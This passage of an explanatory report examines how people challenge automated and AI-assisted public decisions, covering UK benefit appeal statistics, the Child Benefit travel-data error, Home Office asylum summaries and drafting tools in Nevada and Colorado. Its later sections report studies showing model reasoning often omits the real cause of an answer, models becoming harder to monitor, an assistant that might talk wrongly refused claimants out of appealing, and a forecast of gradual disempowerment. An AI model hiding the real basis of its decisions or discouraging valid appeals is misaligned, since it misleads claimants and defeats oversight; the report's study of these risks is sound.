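Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true at once, and a lender has little reason to send one that exposes its own wrongdoing. Sending them all would also be difficult, because characteristics can combine. For example, a lender that refused a Black woman might also have refused a white woman or a Black man with the same application, but approved a white man. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, three characteristics produce seven combinations to check, and ten produce 1,023.

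Wrong data is a separate problem, and whether anyone notices it can depend on the wording of the explanation. The lender's phrase "£200 higher" gives Maya no figure to compare with her payslip. If the lender had written "if your income had been £2,250", she would have seen immediately that she already earned more. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income. They conclude that the bank would do better to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

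Some errors take expertise to recognise. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He could argue this only if he knew how diet, iron and his illness were connected.

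Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. Maya could ask what it would decide at £2,350, or if she were a man. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote accept that this would be expensive and do not say how much it is worth spending.

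The case worker may matter more than the questions, because people who see nothing wrong with a decision have no reason to ask about it. In the British credit experiment, the people who felt more confident about disagreeing were no better at noticing when they should.

### How many people appeal

Appeal records show what happens when people try to correct real decisions. Some of the most detailed records cover Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit. A health professional assesses the claimant and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes the decision, so the figures provide a baseline for human decisions. A claimant who disagrees must first ask DWP to reconsider and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The table uses DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), which covers decisions from January 2021 to December 2025.

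| | New claims and transfers from an older benefit | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Claimant asked DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
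| Share of all decisions appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Share of all decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Claimants in the first column won 65% of hearings, but people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't apply that rate to all decisions. We also can't infer from the 3% at the bottom that the other 97% were right, because nobody knows how many undisputed decisions were wrong. Including awards that DWP changed on reconsideration or conceded before a hearing, roughly 7% of decisions changed at some stage, some of them because the claimant brought new evidence.

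Success rates vary widely by type of case. Between April and June 2026, claimants won 67% of PIP hearings but only 45% of those about Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In immigration and asylum cases, judges allowed 38% of the appeals they decided, but they decided fewer than half of the appeals that ended in those months. The tribunal struck out 17% because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier, so about as many appeals failed for this reason as succeeded.

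Nobody seems to have published appeal figures for the same kind of decision before and after an authority automated it. One reason may be that authorities do not follow up their automated decisions closely enough. In *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office examined decisions on income tax, parental benefit and learner driver permits, and found that automation had made the agencies more efficient but that their control and follow-up were inadequate.

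Even with such figures, it would be hard to tell whether automation had made things better or worse. Suppose that before automation, 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and half of the people wrongly refused appeal and win. After automation, 200 of every 1,000 are wrong, but only a quarter of those people appeal and win. The tribunal overturns 50 of every 1,000 refusals in both periods, although the share of refusals that are wrong has doubled.

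### Why people don't appeal

A low appeal rate is only sometimes a sign of satisfaction. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) draws on interviews with 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were happy with their award, while others were worn out or thought that DWP would not change its mind. Some could not remember reading that they could dispute the decision, although DWP's letters include this information. One, whose claim DWP had refused, said, "I don't remember seeing anything written on the letter saying you could challenge."

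Some people also give up after the first stage of a challenge. Disability Rights UK summarises a DWP survey of claimants who did not appeal after a reconsideration left the decision unchanged. The most common reason, given by 37%, was that an appeal would be too stressful. A fifth said they were too unwell, and a fifth did not expect the award to change. The law reform charity JUSTICE adds in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* that people often focus on applying for other benefits instead.

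JUSTICE infers from the high success rate at hearings that many more claimants have a wrong decision and never appeal it. This is probably right, because the stress and illness that lead some claimants to stop have little to do with how strong their cases are. The success rate alone doesn't prove it, since those who stopped may have had weaker cases. In the first column of the PIP table, at least half of completed reconsiderations, roughly 300,000 decisions, led to neither a change nor an appeal. If one in five of those claimants would have won at a hearing, that would be 60,000 wrong decisions on top of the roughly 100,000 that tribunals overturned.

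Some people do not know there is anything to appeal, so they would not appear in appeal statistics. David Nolan of Amnesty told Lighthouse Reports (2024) that most of the people Sweden's benefit fraud score selected for investigation did not know they had been selected, and so could hardly challenge it.

An authority has to re-examine unappealed decisions to find out whether people were satisfied with them or didn't know enough to appeal. Michigan's unemployment agency did this with its fraud findings and reversed most of them.

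### Whether individual appeals can fix a faulty system

If Maya proves her real income and gets her loan, the lender may still take 25 points off every other woman's score, just as Robodebt continued after people had won at the tribunal. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a catalogue of such disputes, therefore lists compensation separately from repairing or abandoning a system.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, discussed this problem with 14 European experts on AI regulation and design. The experts considered the French family-benefits fund's fraud score from the perspectives of a flagged claimant and the agency. They thought an individual challenge mostly helps the person who brings it. One said that people who fight for their own privacy are not fighting for "privacy with a big P". The experts expected more from collective challenges, such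 as class actions, but felt that these had not been explored enough in EU law.

They also doubted that explanations or individual challenges would help much if the agency had designed its system to punish people or aimed it mainly at vulnerable groups. These are the opinions of a few specialists, some of whom the researchers already knew, and the claimant in the exercise was fictional.

One expert worried that challenges would overwhelm an institution that handled them properly. British figures give this worry some support. Only 7% of decisions on new PIP claims and transfers led to an appeal, but benefit tribunals received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026 and completed only 31,000. They had 129,000 open cases at the end of June. Correcting a fault that causes many appeals would reduce the number of appeals, so collective challenges might ease the burden.

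Individual challenges can also add up to a collective one, as they did with British Child Benefit. In August 2025, HMRC, the tax authority that pays the benefit, began comparing its records with Home Office travel data to find people who had left the country. It had judged its 2024 pilot a success. But for the full launch it removed an early check of payroll data, according to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026). It then stopped payments to more than 23,000 people.

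One family could see only that HMRC had mistaken a short trip for emigration, but hundreds of households in Northern Ireland reported the same mistake, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. Some had taken cheaper flights through Dublin. Families in Britain then came forward too. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries in October and changed its process. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that by April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 people whose claims it had suspended were eligible.

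The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants about these checks by February 2026. If staff had recorded why people were calling, HMRC might have noticed the problem without formal appeals or the press. Its own measures concentrated on fraud and error, so they were not much help. HMRC estimated that the scheme had returned £14 for every £1 it cost, but could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average to get their payments back. It has since apologised, backdated the missing payments and made the revised checks part of its routine work.

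Appeals can also reveal faulty decisions if someone examines them. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Determining the SGI*, shortcuts that the social insurance agency took during and after the pandemic made decisions more likely to be based on wrong information and contributed to a rise in reassessments.

One person's court case can also help others. In November 2026, the High Court found that a council had unlawfully charged a disabled activist, Andy Mitchell, more than £1,100. Disability News Service's *Thousands of disabled people could benefit* (2026) reported that the ruling on Universal Credit and council tax could help people across England and Wales.

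The Child Benefit error was discovered within about three months, partly because it was easy to recognise. A mother in Belfast who was recorded as having emigrated would know that was wrong without any explanation. Maya's lender could probably go on giving women lower scores for much longer, because each woman it refused would receive a true statement about her income and have no obvious reason to compare her letter with a man's. Complaints are unlikely to expose this kind of fault, however many people it affects, so someone has to test the model or compare its results for men and women.

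## Language models and AI agents as administrators

An investigator could read the lender's scorecard and see that Maya lost 25 points for being a woman, but a language model has no such scorecard. Governments have nevertheless begun to use language models in decisions about individuals, mostly to summarise files or draft documents for officials who then decide.

### Who uses them, and who decides

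| Authority | What the AI produces | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| UK Home Office, asylum claims | Summaries of interviews and of information about countries | An official must read all the evidence and decide |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | A draft ruling | A referee holds the hearing and must approve the ruling |
| Colorado, unemployment claims (a trial on past cases) | Follow-up questions for the claimant or employer | An adjudicator edits the questions and decides |
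| United Arab Emirates, federal government | Planned AI agents for half of government operations | "Human leads, AI enables", in an official's words |

The Home Office has two tools for asylum cases. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches official information about claimants' home countries and writes an answer. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and that the Home Office does not tell claimants about them. The investigation is based on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies. Neither tool is on Britain's algorithm register. The group dates the full launch of the summary tool to April 2026, but in an answer of 20 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister said it was not yet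 in operational use.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials in the pilot who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group and made decisions of about the same quality. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, whereas officials now work with summaries that almost nobody has checked.

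Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries while officials were processing an estimated 70,000 cases. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. We can't compare these figures directly with the pilot's 9% because it is unclear what counts as a failure. If the sample was random, it was large enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. But the checks did little for individual claimants. If 22% of the 70,000 cases had a summary that would have failed, there were about 15,000 such cases, and the first check found 45 of them.

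Ministers reply, in another answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the summary cannot decide a claim and that officials must read all the evidence. An official who does so can catch a bad summary, but the pilot summaries had no page references, so checking one sentence could mean searching the whole transcript.

Nevada's tool goes further by writing the reasons for a ruling. In March 2026 the state's employment agency expected to introduce it within weeks. A referee still hears the evidence, but a Google system then reads the documents and the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee reviews the draft for another 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency does not ask people for consent to use the system. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong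 Nevada law or missed documents, but the agency's director says it has fixed these faults.

The contract requires nine in ten of the system's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. If ten of every hundred drafts were wrong and a referee caught eight of them, the referee would still sign two wrong rulings. Referees working alone might make more errors, but the agency does not seem to have published a comparison. The agency has changed its claims about speed. Nevada wrote in an account for NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, that decisions had taken days or weeks to prepare. The agency later told The Nevada Independent that the process without AI takes between ten minutes and several hours. On those figures, the tool would save time on complicated appeals but not on the simplest ones.

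The best test of whether such help works comes from Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a system that reads an unemployment claim, suggests points to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift, and drafts questions about them. Adjudicators rated it highly, and the questions produced with it were much better than those in old files. But in a randomised trial on past cases, adjudicators with the system did no better, and were no faster, than adjudicators without it. Those without it must also have produced better questions than the old files contained, perhaps because they knew they were in a trial. An agency that compared only results before and after introducing the system would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the AI. The system may have made adjudicators more consistent with each other,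 which would help claimants whose result now depends on which adjudicator handles their claim.

Elsewhere, we mostly have promises. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process claims, while a congresswoman says some employees report that their claims technology produces incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI agents to transform 50% of its government sectors, services and processes within two years (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). The slogan about humans leading, from ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), does not establish whether a person will read an application before an agent refuses it.

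### Is the stated reason the real one?

Researchers usually cannot tell from a model's internal workings what caused a decision, so they test whether its explanation is faithful by changing something in the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an authority gives a model 100 claims twice, once with an angry email in each file and once without, and the email turns 20 approvals into refusals. If the model's reasons mention the email in five of those 20 cases, they are faithful about the email 25% of the time.

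In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

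Other tests give very different figures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to both questions, with an argument for each, in 13% of pairs, while the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04%. The same Claude model was therefore almost perfectly consistent in this test but usually left out the real influence on its answer in another, and a company selling it to a benefits agency could truthfully quote either result.

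These measurements come from older models answering quiz questions, and nobody seems to have published similar figures for real benefit or asylum decisions. Newer models may be harder to check this way. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An authority could still run the experiment with the angry email on its own files, changing a name, a nationality or the tone of a letter. This would show which of these details affect the model's output, even if its stated reasons are false. Without such tests, even a clear explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act might give a justification for the decision instead of its cause.

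When a Nevada referee signs a decision drafted by a language model, the stated reasons may not be the referee's own. The referee may have disbelieved a witness for a reason missing from the draft, but approved the draft because its result seemed right. The claimant then receives the model's reasons under the referee's name and may spend her next appeal arguing against a point that did not affect the referee's decision.

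An official who relies on one of the British summaries could give sincere reasons that rest on a mistake. Suppose a woman told her interviewer that the police had come for her twice, but the summary mentions only one visit. The official might write that the police seemed to have lost interest in her. She would think the official had ignored what she said, and neither of them would suspect the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary.

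An omission like this is harder to catch than invented details, such as the job duties in the Canadian refusal. A legal opinion for Open Rights Group warns that the Home Office may be breaking data protection law if it gives people no chance to correct inaccurate summaries. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the opinion says both tools do more than organise the evidence, because they create new text for the official to consider.

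### Does a fluent explanation inform people or persuade them?

Language models can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study of almost 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

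These findings apply only partly to a refused claim, because they show what AI can do when its task is to persuade, and an authority would presumably tell its model to explain. Joan also knows her own wages and has money at stake, so she may be harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about a policy. But she might take the authority's assistant for a neutral adviser, whereas debate audiences know that someone is trying to persuade them. Nobody seems to have measured how far AI can persuade people about their own benefit claims.

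If an authority chose between versions of an assistant based on satisfaction scores or the number of appeals, it could easily favour the one that talks people out of appealing, without meaning to.

Suppose 100 people are wrongly refused money and another 100 are rightly refused. With a plain letter, 40 people in each group appeal, for a total of 80. An assistant that informs people might raise this to 60 among the wrongly refused and lower it to 20 among the rightly refused, leaving the total unchanged. An assistant that only persuades people not to appeal might lower both figures to 20, for a total of 40. An official who wanted fewer appeals would choose the second assistant, even though 20 wrongly refused people who would have appealed after a plain letter would no longer get their money.

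### Can citizens' own AI tools restore the balance?

Joan could give her letter and payslips to a chatbot. A good one would probably identify the £560 week, ask what had happened, and draft an appeal arguing that the £200 should count as spring income. This would take her little time or money, and it might help people who find appeals too stressful or do not know how to begin.

The Australian legal scholar Janina Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people's use of language models has drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. This is encouraging if the extra work comes from people with good grounds who would once have given up, but less so if it comes from hopeless claims or long, padded versions of ordinary ones. We can't tell which from the workload alone.

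No published trial seems to have tested whether an AI assistant helps refused claimants with their appeals. The closest evidence may be from medicine. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of invented medical problems. Some could ask a language model for help, and the others used whatever they normally would. When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the people without them.

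One problem was that people often left out information the models needed. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting people for it. But the same could happen with a benefit letter. Joan's appeal depends on the back pay, and she might not think to mention it.

A chatbot can also get the procedure wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reported an October test of seven chatbots in which 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The test did not cover appeals, but appeal rules also vary from place to place, and someone who trusts a wrong date could lose her right to appeal. This mistake is less likely if she uploads her decision letter, which gives the chatbot the deadline.

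Even a flawless assistant would have only the information the authority had disclosed about a decision. It could help Joan with her refusal, since she has the rule and can get her payslips. It could help much less with a risk score she had never heard of, or with the case of an asylum claimant who cannot see the summary of her interview. The assistant should also be independent of the authority. The UAE plans to offer the public a government assistant called Mira from March 2027, according to Gulf News. Mira may be very good at filling in forms, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on it alone when deciding whether to challenge the government.

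Authorities may respond to a rise in appeals by automating more of their work. Nevada planned its drafting tool after the pandemic left it with a huge backlog of appeals. Claimants could soon use chatbots to write appeals that agencies use models to answer, and the referee might be the only person who reads both the appeal and the reply.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their governments in small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power. Simplified, the part of their argument about states goes like this:

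1. States serve people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because states need them to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the army. Officials can also question or refuse a cruel order.
2. AI could take over much of this work. Governments would have good reasons to let it, such as lower costs, more consistent decisions and competition with other states.
3. A government that depended less on people would have less reason to look after them, and the people would have less power to make it do so.

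Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they do not need to tax them.

They also expect citizens to find government harder to understand. People can question a human official, but an AI system's decisions might be too complex for anyone to review without more AI. Governments might also write laws that suit machines better than people, and citizens would then need AI to understand the law. Daily life could still seem good, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. People would still be able to vote, but they could no longer tell what to object to.

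All of this is a forecast. The paper supports it with mechanisms and historical comparisons, not measurements, and qualifies most of its claims about states with "might". Governments are adopting AI, and some are using it in rules as well as individual cases. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that using AI in American rulemaking could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Gulf News reports that Abu Dhabi is making its government rules readable by AI. These reports do not show that rules have become harder for people to follow. Preparing a rule for a machine could make the rule clearer, since someone has to decide what its vague words mean.

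SyRI and Robodebt also suggest that secrecy was a bigger obstacle to understanding than complexity in the past. This does not necessarily contradict Kulveit and colleagues, because they are describing the future.

### Explanations, logs and simpler rules

The most hopeful reply to this forecast is that AI could explain decisions to individuals better than officials ever have. It could patiently answer as many questions as Joan has, at any hour and in her own language. The car mechanic in the Austrian study, who understood more when he could keep asking questions, would probably prefer this to a letter. It would also be cheap enough to offer to everyone, which is an advantage over a helpline.

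But if Joan tells an assistant about her back pay and it can only repeat the rule, she is no better off than the Australians who phoned about a Robodebt and reached someone who could not explain it. For the assistant to help her, the conversation would have to count as evidence, and someone with the power to correct the decision would have to review it. These benefits are also predictions, and they depend on the explanations accurately reflecting how the decision was made.

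A more modest proposal is to keep complete logs. An agent's software can record every document the agent opens, every instruction it receives and every draft it produces. With the log and the same version of the model, an auditor could rerun a case with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, regardless of whether the model's stated reasons were true.

The auditor would need access, however, and the Home Office has refused to release even the instructions given to its summarising tool. Auditors with 70,000 logs would also have far too much to read and would probably use AI to search them, which is the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. This worry seems less serious if people verify what the AI finds. It may take AI to notice that claims from one district fail unusually often, but a person can then pick 50 of those claims and check the facts. People would still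 not know about any faults that the AI missed.

A third possibility is to keep the rules simple enough for people to understand. Abiri recommends public rulebooks with stable change logs, so people can see when a rule changed, and remedies that correct a faulty rule as well as the individual result. SCHUFA's new score showed that simplification is possible when there is enough pressure.

AI could make this harder, though, because it weakens a practical limit on complexity. A benefit with 400 conditions is difficult to run if staff have to learn them all, but much easier if a model applies them. Some of those conditions might make the benefit fairer. A rule that counts wages in the week they arrive is easy to follow, but it is the reason Joan lost her money. A rule based on when she earned them would be fairer but longer. Nobody knows whether governments will use AI to write better exceptions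 or simply more of them.

Explanations, logs and simpler rules would make government easier to understand, but a government that needs its citizens less may still have no reason to listen to them. An AI helpline could have explained income averaging, at almost no cost, to everyone who received a Robodebt letter. But people who understood it might have stopped paying, and the department had promised to recover the money.
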